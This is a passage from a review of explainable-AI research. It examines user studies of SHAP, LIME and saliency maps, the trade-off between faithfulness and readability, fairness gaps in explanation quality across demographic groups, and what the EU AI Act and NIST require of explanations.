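Verbal descriptions are also an imperfect test of understanding, since people can repeat what they have just read. Miller cites Michael Scriven's argument that recalling facts is not enough, and that someone who understands a topic should be able to answer new questions about it. Douglas Walton, whose work Miller also reviews, proposed that the explainer examine the listener in this way to distinguish real understanding from claimed understanding, which is all that questionnaires measure.

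### Can people predict the model?

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran both kinds of simulation test with 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One neural network classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another used census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. The forward simulation test had four steps:

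1. Participants studied 16 examples with the model's predictions but no explanations.
2. They predicted the model's output for new inputs.
3. They studied the same 16 examples again, now with explanations.
4. They predicted the output for the same new inputs again.

In the counterfactual test, participants saw an input with the model's output and predicted the output for an altered copy, first without an explanation of the original prediction and then with one. Hase and Bansal balanced the inputs between those the model got right and those it got wrong, so that participants could not succeed by guessing the true answer.

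They tested five kinds of explanation: LIME, anchors, a path of small edits that ends in a different prediction, similar typical cases (prototypes), and a combination of all four. On the census data, participants averaged 71% before they saw explanations, and LIME raised their accuracy by 11 points, give or take 9. On the film reviews, no method made a clear difference, and the largest gain was 4 points. Across both data sets, prototypes raised accuracy on the counterfactual test by 10 points, give or take 9. (The prototype method is a model of its own, not a post hoc explanation of the other one.)

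The evidence for these two gains is fairly weak. Hase and Bansal collected more than 2,100 responses, but from only 39 completed tests spread over ten combinations of method and data. Two of their twenty main comparisons were significant at the 5% level, and we would expect one to be significant by chance even if no explanation helped. Participants also answered the same questions twice, so practice may account for part of a gain. Because the margins of error are wide, a method with no significant effect may still help a little.

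Participants also rated how well each explanation revealed the model's reasons. These ratings did not predict how much an explanation helped on the counterfactual test. People rated the combined explanation among the best, yet it improved accuracy on the census data by only 0.3 points. Lage and colleagues had found that ratings followed response times, but they asked how hard the rules were to use. People may simply be better judges of their own effort than of their own understanding. (Faster participants in that study also earned more per hour, which could have coloured their ratings.)

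### Data scientists with real tools

*Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) studied data scientists who use explanation software at work. The researchers planted common problems in census data, drawing on pilot interviews in which six data scientists had described such problems. Eleven others, each given a printed tutorial, then explored the data and a trained model. Five used SHAP on boosted decision trees, and six used the plots of a generalised additive model, which is transparent because each feature has its own curve.

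| Planted problem | Found by |
|---|---|
| Ages of some high earners replaced with the average, 38 | 4 of 11 |
| Data from 1994 used for present-day predictions | 10 of 11 |
| One type of employer listed under three names | 1 of 11 |
| Education recorded in two columns | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours split into arbitrary bands | 3 of 11 |
| Only 20 misclassified cases from which to improve the model | 8 of 11 |

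The duplicate education column matters especially for SHAP, because SHAP can split credit between copied columns. Eleven people are too few for reliable percentages, and because there was no comparison group working without a tool, we can't tell how many problems the participants would have found anyway.

Kaur and colleagues followed this up with a survey of 197 data scientists. Few participants could accurately describe what the plots showed. Many trusted the tools too much, partly because they were publicly available and produced professional-looking charts. Participants leaned towards deploying the model even though they had noticed suspicious things about it, and even when the researchers showed them manipulated explanations that made no sense. More experienced data scientists did this less.

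Perhaps the most telling result is that trained people misread even the transparent model's curves, which are the model itself and so can't be unfaithful to it. Better scores alone would not have solved that problem.

### Adding words and choosing familiar features

Some developers try to make SHAP easier to understand by adding text. Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo (2025), in *ContextualSHAP*, built software that sends SHAP plots to a language model along with descriptions of the features, the purpose of the model and the reader's level of expertise. This is an attempt at the social part of Miller's account. They tried it on a model that predicts liver disease from blood tests, and asked people to rate how understandable the results were on a scale from 1 to 5:

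| Participants | SHAP plot only | Plot with generic text | Plot with tailored text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 lay people | 1.55 | 2.64 | 3.28 |
| 2 doctors | 3.25 | 3.90 | 4.20 |

With seven participants, these numbers are only a first indication, as Dwiyanti and colleagues acknowledge. They also measure how well people felt they understood. The text could make people feel they understand the model better when they don't, because it mixes the SHAP scores with general medical knowledge. For one patient, it linked a high enzyme level to possible alcohol use, although the SHAP scores contain no information about drinking. A lay reader could easily conclude that the model had detected it. In early trials, the language model also confused the average prediction with the patient's own, and the developers had to add instructions to prevent this.

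In *Explaining AI Without Code*, Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026) extended a program for people who don't write code with KernelSHAP and two methods that describe the whole model. They tested it with ten novices and ten experts. At least 80% completed each task, and the KernelSHAP task had the lowest completion rate. Participants generated and analysed explanations, but they were not asked to predict what the model would do. Novices tended to rate the explanations more highly, while experts found them less complete, but the difference was not significant at the 5% level.

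Abarca and colleagues also report that explanations improved people's confidence in the system. Their study can't show this, because every participant saw explanations and nobody measured confidence beforehand. The trust questionnaire was rather unreliable too. Its internal consistency, the degree to which its questions measure the same thing, was 0.60, and researchers usually want at least 0.70.

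Rewording an explanation helps little if the reader doesn't understand the features in it. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues therefore asked people to rate how well they understood each feature in two data sets, one about phone customers and one about smokers' health (*Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, 2026). They trained one model on the five most informative features, and another on the five best understood of the eight or nine most informative. For the health data, the second model used age and weight in place of serum creatinine and an enzyme called GTP. They then turned the SHAP scores of both models into sentences.

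Their two evaluations produced different results. When 59 people rated explanations one at a time on a scale from 10 to 50, the version with familiar features scored 1.03 points higher for the phone data and 0.08 points higher for the health data, but neither difference was significant. When 60 other people saw both versions side by side and chose the one they understood better, they picked familiar features in 185 of 300 choices for the phone data and 200 of 300 for the health data. These results are compatible because a direct comparison can detect smaller differences than separate ratings. However, preferring a familiar feature such as "weight" to "serum creatinine" does not show that people can predict the model's output any better.

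Rossberg and colleagues found that choosing familiar features barely reduced accuracy compared with the other five-feature model. Limiting the model to five features reduced accuracy more. On the health data, both small models had a balanced accuracy (the average over smokers and non-smokers) of about 75.5%, whereas a model with all 24 features reached 83%. The method works only before training, so a lender with an existing model would have to replace it to get the more familiar explanation.

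## Do formally better explanations help people understand more?

Choosing familiar features makes an explanation easier to read, whether or not it satisfies the axioms. Lundberg and Lee claimed that explanations that satisfy the axioms also agree better with human intuition. If they are right, nobody has to choose between a mathematically sound explanation and a comprehensible one.

### Asking people to divide the credit

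Lundberg and Lee tested the claim by giving people two problems online. In one, 30 participants learned a sickness score that is 5 if a patient has only a fever or only a cough, 2 if the patient has both, and 0 if the patient has neither. They then divided a score of 2 between the two symptoms. The Shapley value gives each symptom 1, which is the average of the 5 it adds when counted first and the −3 it adds when counted second.

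In the other problem, 52 participants read about three men who together earned $1 for each question their best scorer got right. The men got 5, 4 and 0 right, so they earned $5. Their Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0, since the second man adds $4 if he is counted before the first and nothing otherwise. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero would give the first man all $5. Lundberg and Lee report that participants' answers agreed much more closely with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT.

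This evidence for the axioms is weaker than it sounds. Lundberg and Lee published only the most common answer to each problem, so we don't know how many people gave it. Both problems also told people to divide up a total, which makes efficiency part of the question. In the sickness problem, anyone who splits 2 in half agrees with SHAP. In the other, someone who divides $5 in proportion to 5 and 4 gets $2.78 and $2.22, which rounds to SHAP's answer of $3 and $2.

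The participants also knew the model before they started. Lundberg and Lee assumed that a good explanation should match the one given by someone who understands the model. They did not test whether someone who doesn't understand the model can learn about it from the scores, and the sickness problem suggests that the scores could mislead such a person. The sickness score rises from 2 to 5 when the cough clears up, but a reader who sees only "fever 1, cough 1" would probably expect it to fall to 1.

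### The questions people ask

In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar and colleagues argue that Shapley values are poorly suited to the reasons people want explanations. They take three reasons from the legal scholars Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas: respect for the person affected, guidance on how to get a different result, and a basis for debating whether the model's rules are justified.

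Someone who wants an explanation as a matter of respect usually has a particular alternative in mind, as Miller found, and that alternative may not be the model's average output. Kumar and colleagues add that there may be no input that produces the average. If a model gives half of all applicants 0 and the other half 100, the average is 50, but nobody expects that score. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) proposes faithfulness metrics for maps that answer contrastive questions about images, such as why a model answered "sports car" and not "convertible". These metrics mask parts of the image, so they can test whether such a map describes the model accurately, but not whether it helps anyone.

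Kumar and colleagues also object to averaging over all coalitions, because people prefer some causes to others. In an example from Miller, a beetle grows long wings if it lives at a certain temperature and has either of two mutations. People tend to cite the temperature, the only necessary cause. Kumar and colleagues consider this preference fundamentally at odds with dividing the credit among all three causes, but that slightly overstates the conflict. For a beetle with both mutations, the Shapley values are ⅔ for temperature and ⅙ for each mutation, so temperature does come first. For a beetle with only one mutation, temperature and the mutation get ½ each, so the scores don't show which of the two could have been replaced.

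Shapley values are a weak guide to what to change. In the drug dose example, a positive value did not mean that a higher dose would help. Choosing a desirable outcome as the baseline does not solve this. A healthy patient has a sickness score of 0, but if a patient with both symptoms gets rid of only one, the score rises from 2 to 5. The Shapley value averages the effect of changing a single feature with other contributions.

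Kumar and colleagues cite fieldwork by Samir Passi and Steven Jackson in a corporate data science team, where managers declared a model useful because its most important features matched their business intuition. When other features didn't match, a data scientist explained that models use "a lot of complex math". Kumar and colleagues also cite an experiment by Hilde Weerts and others, who found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether predictions were correct.

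Managers could misuse any list of important features in the same way, so these last findings are not specific to the Shapley value. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that many of their criticisms also apply to other methods. But their argument shows that satisfying the axioms is not evidence that an explanation answers the user's question.

### Scores that add up, or scores that people can read

A reader can benefit from efficiency only by taking in all the scores. Suppose three features score 5, 3 and 1, and thirty others score −0.1 each. The total is 6, but a chart of the top three features adds up to 9. A chart of all 33 would give the correct total but be tedious to read, and images have far more features. *Saliency Cards* (2022), which proposes a standard way to document saliency methods, treats minimality as a separate property, partly because noise can hide the pattern that matters.

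As with the loan scores, a single bar for all the other features restores the total. Here that bar would be −3, the same length as the second feature's bar, although none of the features it combines matters much on its own. A combined bar can also hide the features' effects. If fifteen of the small features scored +0.9 and fifteen scored −0.9, the bar would be zero, and the reader would not suspect that they mattered.

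Grouping related features gives the reader more useful information. A lender could put thirty details of an applicant's payment history under one heading. Adding up their separate scores leaves the scores of other features unchanged. Treating the group as one player takes less computation but can change the other scores if the groups interact.

*MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, 2026) explains predictions about images in terms of shapes. It divides an image into connected bright and dark shapes, labels each by size and geometry (for example, "large elongated"), and uses them as the players in KernelSHAP. The explanation can then be put into words, for example that a large elongated structure and a small circle support a prediction. The scores add up over a few shapes instead of thousands of pixels, but "large elongated" could describe a snake or a road.

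Sparse methods give up efficiency to get a short list. LIME limits the number of non-zero coefficients. Suppose that in our example it may use only the three largest features, switches each feature off in half of the altered copies, and weights all the copies equally. The coefficients are still 5, 3 and 1. The other thirty features lower the output by 1.5 on average across the copies, and the linear model includes this average in its constant, so its output for the original input is 1.5 too high.

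If we require efficiency, the three scores must sum to 6, and the best fit with KernelSHAP's weights is 4, 2 and 0. Each score includes a third of the missing −3, so a feature that raises the output by 1 appears to have no effect.

Poor readability can keep a method from being tested on people. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) dropped SHAP, Integrated Gradients and the plain gradient from a large user study after a pilot, because the maps were too noisy to be useful. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) describe a general trade-off between faithfulness and readability. Giving people all of a model's parameters would be a complete and faithful explanation that nobody could understand, while a simple approximation is easy to understand but may mislead.

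### More accurate and harder to read: interaction scores

Interaction scores instead make the explanation longer. For the patient with both symptoms, they are 5 for the fever, 5 for the cough and −8 for the combination. These are the coefficients from the first step of the uniqueness proof, and splitting the −8 equally between the two symptoms gives their Shapley values of 1 and 1. Both explanations add up to 2, but only the longer one lets a reader work out that the score would be 5 without the cough.

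Interaction scores also distinguish models that ordinary scores cannot, such as 2x₁ + 3x₂ + 4x₁x₂ and 4x₁ + 5x₂ at (1, 1). The scores for x₁, x₂ and their interaction are 2, 3 and 4 in the first model and 4, 5 and 0 in the second.

But 33 features form 528 pairs, and larger groups can interact as well. In the product x₁x₂x₃, for example, no pair has an effect without the third feature. An explanation limited to single features and pairs must either omit such effects, and so lose efficiency, or use a further rule to divide them among the features and pairs.

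The numbers are also harder to use. To find the fever's effect for this patient, the reader has to add the −8 to the fever's 5, which gives −3. New combinations of conditions slowed people down in Lage and colleagues' experiments with rules, and interaction scores probably slow readers down in a similar way.

### An experiment that changed only the faithfulness

These examples show how faithfulness and readability can conflict, but not how much faithfulness people need. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this by making explanations less faithful in measured steps without changing their appearance.

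Each synthetic curve had 200 points that wandered up and down at random, with a peak (class A) or a valley (class B) 30 points wide added somewhere along it. The random part had peaks and valleys of about the same size, so people could hardly tell which one mattered. A heatmap showed them where to look, but not whether to look for a peak or a valley.

The researchers randomly split the 200 participants into four groups. One group saw heatmaps in the right place. For the other three, they shifted the heatmap sideways until only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the decisive region. Everyone practised on 20 curves, with feedback on each answer, and then predicted the class of 20 more without feedback (forward simulation). The heatmaps stayed visible throughout. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

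| Heatmap in the right place | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Described the rule correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.690 | 0.237 | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 0.625 | 0.179 | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 0.544 | 0.131 | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 0.525 | 0.125 | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy fell by 6.6 percentage points from 100% to 85%, but this result was inconclusive because the confidence interval ran from a fall of 14.8 points to a rise of 1.7. Accuracy fell by another 8.1 points from 85% to 70%, which was statistically significant. It differed by only 1.9 points between 70% and 55%, and Baer and colleagues could rule out a fall of 10 points or more.

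They interpret the plateau as a sign of a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70%. This may be right, but the first two falls in accuracy were about the same size, and at 70% people were already close to guessing, so accuracy had little room to fall further. A steady decline that stopped at the level of guessing would look much the same.

Some participants learned the task and others did not, which the averages don't show. With fully correct heatmaps, fewer than half of the participants (23 of 51) reached 80% accuracy, or at least 16 of the 20 test curves, while many of the others did no better than chance. In the 70% and 55% groups, nobody got more than 15 right. Less faithful heatmaps seem to have reduced the number of people who learned the task, rather than making everyone slightly worse.

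Participants who predicted the class well did not always state the rule correctly, and vice versa. Of the 23 successful participants, 12 described the rule correctly, 9 named something else and 2 reported no pattern. In the 85% group, 9 of the 17 people who described the rule correctly scored below 80%. Some participants may have learned to respond to a shape they couldn't put into words, and short written answers are hard to classify. Across all four groups, 23 people described only the heatmap, for instance saying that the AI looked at the hot areas.

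People judged their own understanding poorly, especially when the heatmaps were wrong. In the group with correct heatmaps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 40% in the 70% group and 37% in the 55% group. Ratings correlated weakly to moderately with accuracy in the group with correct heatmaps, but mostly hardly at all in the others.

Baer and colleagues didn't use a real model in this experiment. They assigned the classes themselves and presented them as an AI's decisions, which let them set the faithfulness exactly. The errors of a real attribution method may look quite different from a heatmap shifted sideways. The simulated AI also never made a mistake, so a heatmap that was right about the AI was also right about the task. The experiment had no group without heatmaps, so we can't tell whether the 70% version was merely uninformative or actively distracting.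 It also varied only where the heatmap pointed, so it doesn't test whether scores should add up.

### What happens with real methods and photographs

Earlier studies that compared existing methods on images had less encouraging results. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), 50 people used saliency maps to judge which of two concepts mattered more to a model. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

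Colin and colleagues ran a much larger experiment with 1,150 people. Participants studied images with the model's labels and a saliency map, then predicted the model's labels for new images without a map. The researchers divided their accuracy by that of people who trained without maps, so a value above 1 means the maps helped. One model used the background to tell huskies from wolves, another sorted leaves into two plant families, and a third often confused two kinds of fox. Grad-CAM, one of the methods they tested, makes a coarse heatmap from the gradients at a late layer of the network.

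| Map shown during training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Map unrelated to the model | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

The improvement was significant for the first three methods on the dogs, and for SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and the gradient on the leaves. No method helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that a map shows which part of an image influences the model, but not which feature of that part. If it highlights a fox's ear, the viewer still doesn't know whether the model responds to the ear's shape or its colour. In line with this, maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike.

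They also found that faithfulness predicted usefulness poorly, and might even be negatively related to it. However, they measured faithfulness with the deletion test, which has weaknesses, so the finding is at least as much evidence against that test as against faithfulness.

The same caution applies to a study by Nguyen and colleagues, in which 320 lay people judged whether an image classifier's labels were correct. Everyone saw the model's confidence, and most also saw a heatmap or three similar training images. On a mixture of ordinary and deliberately altered photographs, participants' average accuracy was 72.4% with the confidence alone, 72.6% with Grad-CAM heatmaps and 76.1% with the similar images. On dog breeds, the figures were 61.7%, 60.6% and 57.2%, in the same order.

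The automatic measures correlated poorly with people's performance. But these measures check whether the heatmap falls inside a box that someone drew around the object, so a faithful heatmap of a model that recognises huskies by the snow should fail. A more revealing comparison is with a heatmap that outlined the most prominent object without using the classifier. People scored 72.1% and 61.7% with it, about the same as with Grad-CAM, so whatever Grad-CAM showed about the model made no visible difference to their performance.

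*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared LIME, Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation with 166 participants, whose tasks included estimating how accurate a classifier was. Trust and satisfaction did not differ between the methods. Grad-CAM helped people most, while guided backpropagation did best on the mathematical metrics. But in Adebayo's randomisation tests, guided backpropagation's maps did not depend on what the network had learned, so the metrics that favour it may be flawed. Kares and colleagues found that some metrics were associated with people's understanding, but often in a counterintuitive direction.

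In the MorphoSHAP study, better metrics again brought no clear gain in performance. On ImageNet photographs, MorphoSHAP scored better than Grad-CAM on insertion (0.88 against 0.69, higher is better) and deletion (0.13 against 0.25, lower is better). But when 43 people saw only the highlighted region of an image, they named the object correctly 89.7% of the time with MorphoSHAP and 91.7% with Grad-CAM. MorphoSHAP was far ahead only on preference, where people chose it in 60.1% of trials and Grad-CAM in 15.2%. Prabhakaran and colleagues call the naming task forward simulation, but participants identified the object and did not predict the model's output. They also report that people decided fastest with MorphoSHAP, although the differences were not significant.

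These results are compatible with Baer and colleagues' experiment. Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation also differ in sharpness, colour and how much they highlight, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of faithfulness. The differences in faithfulness may also have been too small to matter. People can recognise a dog without an explanation, but with the random curves they had only the explanations to rely on. The tasks also differed, and someone can learn to predict a model's labels without getting better at spotting its mistakes.

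*How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a systematic review, found that other kinds of explanation usually outperformed saliency maps. Saliency maps may be a weak format for many of these tasks, in which case making them more faithful will help only up to a point.

### Do guarantees or results matter more?

The argument for putting formal guarantees first is that users can't check an explanation themselves. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, more than a third of the people with the worst heatmaps believed they understood the AI. A proof does not depend on who took part in a study or how they felt about it. But an explanation can satisfy all of Shapley's axioms and still mislead people. The scores of 1 and 1 for fever and cough do satisfy them, yet they would mislead most people about what happens when the cough goes away.

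Colin and colleagues would judge explanations by testing them on people, and they define a useful explanation as one that helps people predict the model's output. This definition excludes explanations that are correct but that people can't understand. It also makes the result depend on the test images. If a classifier is nearly always right, a map that outlines the object will help people predict its labels even if the model relies on the background. People would discover the mistake only on images with an unusual background, such as a husky on grass. In their dog and fox experiments, Colin and colleagues avoided this problem by using a set of images on which the model was wrong half the time, but many user studies don't take this precaution.

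A compromise is that guarantees are necessary but not sufficient. The evidence on faithfulness fits this fairly well. Hardly anyone learned the rule from heatmaps that were 30% off, and many people failed to learn it from perfect ones. The heatmaps didn't have to be perfect, though, since 17 people worked out the rule from ones that were 15% off.

The compromise overstates the case for efficiency. None of the three methods that clearly helped people in the husky and wolf task guarantees scores that add up, and neither does LIME, which produced one of the few measurable gains in Hase and Bansal's study. People can therefore learn to predict a model without efficiency, though it may still be essential for someone who has to account for every point of a credit score.

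## Which criteria matter for which purpose?

Subhash and colleagues argue that the properties an explanation needs depend on its context. If an explanation lists features for a heart patient or a loan applicant to change, the list should be short and must not contain false positives, which are features that wouldn't change the model's output if the person acted on them. A scientist studying a model of protein interactions has more time to read and can tolerate false positives, since domain knowledge helps to weed them out, but a false negative could hide a discovery. Subhash and colleagues suggest checking such properties by computer to find promising methods before running expensive studies with people.

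### Four uses

Engineers who debug a model mainly need faithfulness. They want to see everything the model relies on, so false negatives are worse than false positives. Interventional scores suit them better than conditional ones, which can credit a column that the model never uses. They don't need brevity, and they may have to give up robustness, because smoothing the scores can hide the fault they are looking for. Efficiency is convenient but optional, since they can run the model again.

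A rejected applicant needs accurate information about what would change the decision, in terms of features they understand and can influence. Efficiency and symmetry matter little here. If changing either of two interchangeable features would be enough, advice to change the easier one is more useful than equal credit for both. The explanation may also have to be less robust, because no attribution method can always point to a helpful change and also vary continuously with the input.

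An auditor looking for discrimination needs a value function that fits the legal question. Interventional scores can show whether the program uses the race column, while conditional or causal scores are better for finding proxies for race. The auditor also needs explanations of many decisions and a method that the lender cannot easily manipulate, but the explanations need not be short or simply worded.

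Good scores for an explanation method do not prove that the model it explains is fair. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, argue that post hoc methods cannot certify that a model reasons in the same way about different groups, because this is a question about interventions, which nobody can answer from observational data without causal assumptions. Proving discrimination can be easier than ruling it out. If sex is one of the model's inputs, an auditor can run the same application twice, changing only that entry, and a different decision proves discrimination.

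A doctor or loan officer who decides with a model's help needs to notice when the model is wrong, so the explanation must be quick to read and faithful, especially when the model errs. The expert usually doesn't need scores that add up exactly. Greater trust in the model doesn't show that the explanation is good. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) cites an experiment by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others in which explanations made people more likely to trust a model even when it was clearly wrong.

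### One refusal explained in three ways

The refused applicant from the first section, who has an income of 40, a debt of 30 and six years in the job, scored 51 when approval takes 55. The lender could send any of these explanations:

- A SHAP list: compared with the average applicant, income −6, debt −5, years in the job +4.
- A counterfactual: with an income of 47 instead of 40, you would have been accepted.
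- A guaranteed rule: we refuse everyone who has an income of at most 43, a debt of at least 30 and at most seven years in the job.

The rule is correct because nobody it covers can score more than 54.8.

| Question | SHAP list | Counterfactual | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| How does the applicant compare with the average? | 7 points lower, divided by feature | No answer | No answer |
| What would have been enough? | No answer | An income of 47 | No answer |
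| What would not have been enough? | No answer | No answer, unless 47 is the minimum | For example, 3 more income and one more year in the job |
| Does it hold for other applicants? | No | No | Yes, for everyone it covers |
| How can someone check it? | Recompute the scores with the same baseline | Run the model once | Prove it for all the inputs it covers |

The SHAP list is a poor basis for advice because it contains neither the threshold nor the effect of a change. Years in the job has a positive score, so the applicant may think there is nothing to gain from increasing it, but two more years would be enough for approval. Sarpong and Commey report that published applied papers have claimed that raising a feature by one unit changes the prediction by the feature's score. Here, one more unit of income adds 0.6 points, but income's score is −6.

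The counterfactual answers the applicant's question only if everything else stays the same. If the applicant finds a new job that pays 47, the years in the job fall to zero and the application scores 43.2, worse than before. The lender should therefore say what the counterfactual holds fixed and list the other routes to approval.

The rule gives the applicant grounds for a complaint, although it doesn't show them how to succeed. If the lender has accepted someone whom the rule covers, either the rule is false or the lender has not followed its own model. For a large neural network, the lender might only be able to offer a rule with known exceptions.

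### Are explanations equally good for everyone?

A method can have high average accuracy and still explain the model poorly for a small group. Suppose 90% of applicants belong to one group and 10% to another, and a method describes the model correctly for 95% of the first group and 70% of the second. The average is 92.5%, which doesn't show that the method is wrong for 30% of the smaller group.

Balagopalan and colleagues measure gaps in faithfulness between groups by how far the worst-served group falls below the average, here 22.5 percentage points, and by the average difference between pairs of groups, here 25 points. They measured faithfulness as agreement between the original model and the simple model that an explanation method fits to it. Their data covered income, law students, intensive-care patients and criminal defendants, and the models' inputs did not include the group labels.

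LIME agreed with the original models more than 85% of the time overall. But when it explained a neural network that predicted whether law students would pass the bar exam, LIME's accuracy for the worst-served racial group was 21.4 points below the average. For a network that predicted income, LIME's accuracy differed by 20.6 points between men and women. The gaps were much smaller for logistic regression, which is closer to the linear models that LIME fits. The worst-served group was not always the smallest.

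Balagopalan and colleagues found no gaps between groups when SHAP used all the features. Efficiency guarantees that SHAP's scores add up to the model's output, whether or not they describe the model well, so this result is not evidence that SHAP treats groups equally. Gaps appeared when the researchers limited SHAP to fewer features, as people often do to make explanations readable.

These gaps matter especially to auditors. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that when a simple model serves as the explanation, its error in estimating the difference in approval rates between two groups equals the difference between its average errors for those groups. Suppose the original model approves 60% of men and 50% of women. If the simple model is right on average for men but overestimates women's approval rate by ten percentage points, it predicts 60% for both groups, and the auditor sees no disparity.

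In *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) compared explanations for different groups on faithfulness, robustness to small changes, agreement between repeated runs, and sparsity. They tested six methods on data about credit, school performance and criminal defendants. Of 162 combinations of method, model, data and measure, 30 (18.5%) showed a statistically significant difference between groups; chance alone would produce about eight. Integrated Gradients showed significant differences in a third of its combinations and SHAP in 30%.

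Dai and colleagues tested faithfulness mainly by adding noise to all but the five highest-scoring features and measuring how much the prediction changed. SHAP did badly here because this test measures something different from efficiency, which does not guarantee a good result on it. A statistically significant difference may still be tiny, as it was in the one case where repeated runs agreed less for one group. Dai and colleagues also point out that a difference in sparsity need not be a fault, since the model may really use more features for one group.

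They give an example of the possible harm, in which a diagnostic model relies on irrelevant details such as the name of the hospital. For male patients, the explanations reveal this, so doctors use their own judgement. For female patients, the explanations wrongly attribute the model's predictions to fever and heart rate, so doctors trust it. Balagopalan and colleagues simulated a similar effect in law school admissions and found that larger gaps in faithfulness led to larger gaps in the accuracy of decisions. They took their assumptions about human behaviour from studies of a different task, so the simulation shows how harm could arise but doesn't measure how much occurs in practice.

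The problem also affects language models. In *Gender Bias in Explainability*, Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025) tested six attribution methods on five models, partly with pairs of sentences that differed only in words such as "he" and "she". They found significant gender differences in faithfulness, robustness and complexity, even in models trained only on unbiased data. They conclude that the explanation methods are mainly responsible. That conclusion may be too strong, because one of the tasks was to identify the gender in a sentence, so the models had to treat the two versions differently. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the reasons language models write for their decisions also vary between demographic groups, most of all in vocabulary complexity and in how certain they sound.

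Retraining the explanation method on balanced data, or to do better on its errors, reduced the gaps between groups in some of Balagopalan and colleagues' experiments but not in others. They warn that forcing explanations to be equally good for every group could make them worse for everyone, and suggest choosing the method that does best for its worst-served group. Even equally faithful explanations might not benefit all groups equally. Popoola and Sheppard add "epistemic fairness", which means that all groups are equally able to understand explanations and act on them, and say that no existing metric measures it.

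### What do official texts ask for?

Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations", from the organisation that used an AI system, of the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions based on most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness count as high-risk (Leaseurope, *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*, 2026), so a refused loan applicant could qualify.

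The right's start date is less clear. In 2026 the EU postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The Act's general application date is still 2 August 2026, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*. Article 86 arguably already applies, because it is in the Act's section on remedies, not among the requirements for high-risk systems. But it covers only high-risk systems, so a lender could argue that the duty starts in December 2027.

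The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published four principles of explainable AI in 2021:

- Explanation: the system gives evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- Meaningful: the intended users can understand them.
- Explanation accuracy: they correctly reflect how the system produced the output.
- Knowledge limits: the system operates only under the conditions for which its developers designed it, and when it is confident enough in its output.

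ISO/IEC TS 6254, a technical specification from 2025, describes ways to meet the explainability needs of different stakeholders over a system's life.

None of Article 86, NIST's principles and the published scope of the ISO/IEC specification mentions efficiency, symmetry or any other formal axiom. NIST's second and third principles correspond to comprehensibility and faithfulness, but set no metric or minimum level for either. A lender therefore can't comply simply by proving that its scores are Shapley values.

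The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted a related right under data protection law in February 2025, after a phone company refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result could be enough, but that disclosing a complex formula is not. A counterfactual is closer to such an explanation than a list of scores is.

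Günther and colleagues doubt that current local post hoc methods can meet such duties. They base this doubt on their informativeness result, which sets a stricter standard than the wording of Article 86, and they acknowledge that the interpretation of such laws is still debated. They also argue that a developer must not simply invent an explanation, and that there should ideally be a way to verify or contest it. Feature scores such as −6, −5 and +4 probably would not describe the "main elements" of a refusal on their own, but they might well do so if the lender also stated the threshold, the baseline and the data it used.

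### What would a reporting checklist reveal?

Sarpong and Commey propose ten items that every study using feature attributions should report. They illustrate them with a SHAP explanation of a credit-risk model:

| Item | Credit-risk example |
|---|---|
| 1. Model and explained output | Boosted decision trees, probability of default for one applicant |
| 2. Features, grouping and display | 14 columns of the data |
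| 3. Baseline | 1,000 reference samples from the training data |
| 4. Value function or distribution of altered inputs | Interventional |
| 5. Path or choice of coalitions | Exact TreeSHAP |
| 6. Axioms satisfied and violated | Satisfies efficiency, symmetry, dummy, additivity and others |
| 7. Approximation error and randomness | Exact computation, no sampling error |
| 8. Sanity checks | Scores change when the model's weights are random |
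| 9. Faithfulness and stability | Infidelity of 0.012 |
| 10. Known failure modes | Income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71 |

This information would make most published bar charts of SHAP scores easier to interpret. The first item gives the unit of a score of −6, such as credit points or percentage points. The third shows whether the comparison is with the average applicant or a successful one. The fourth shows whether a column the model ignores could still receive a score.

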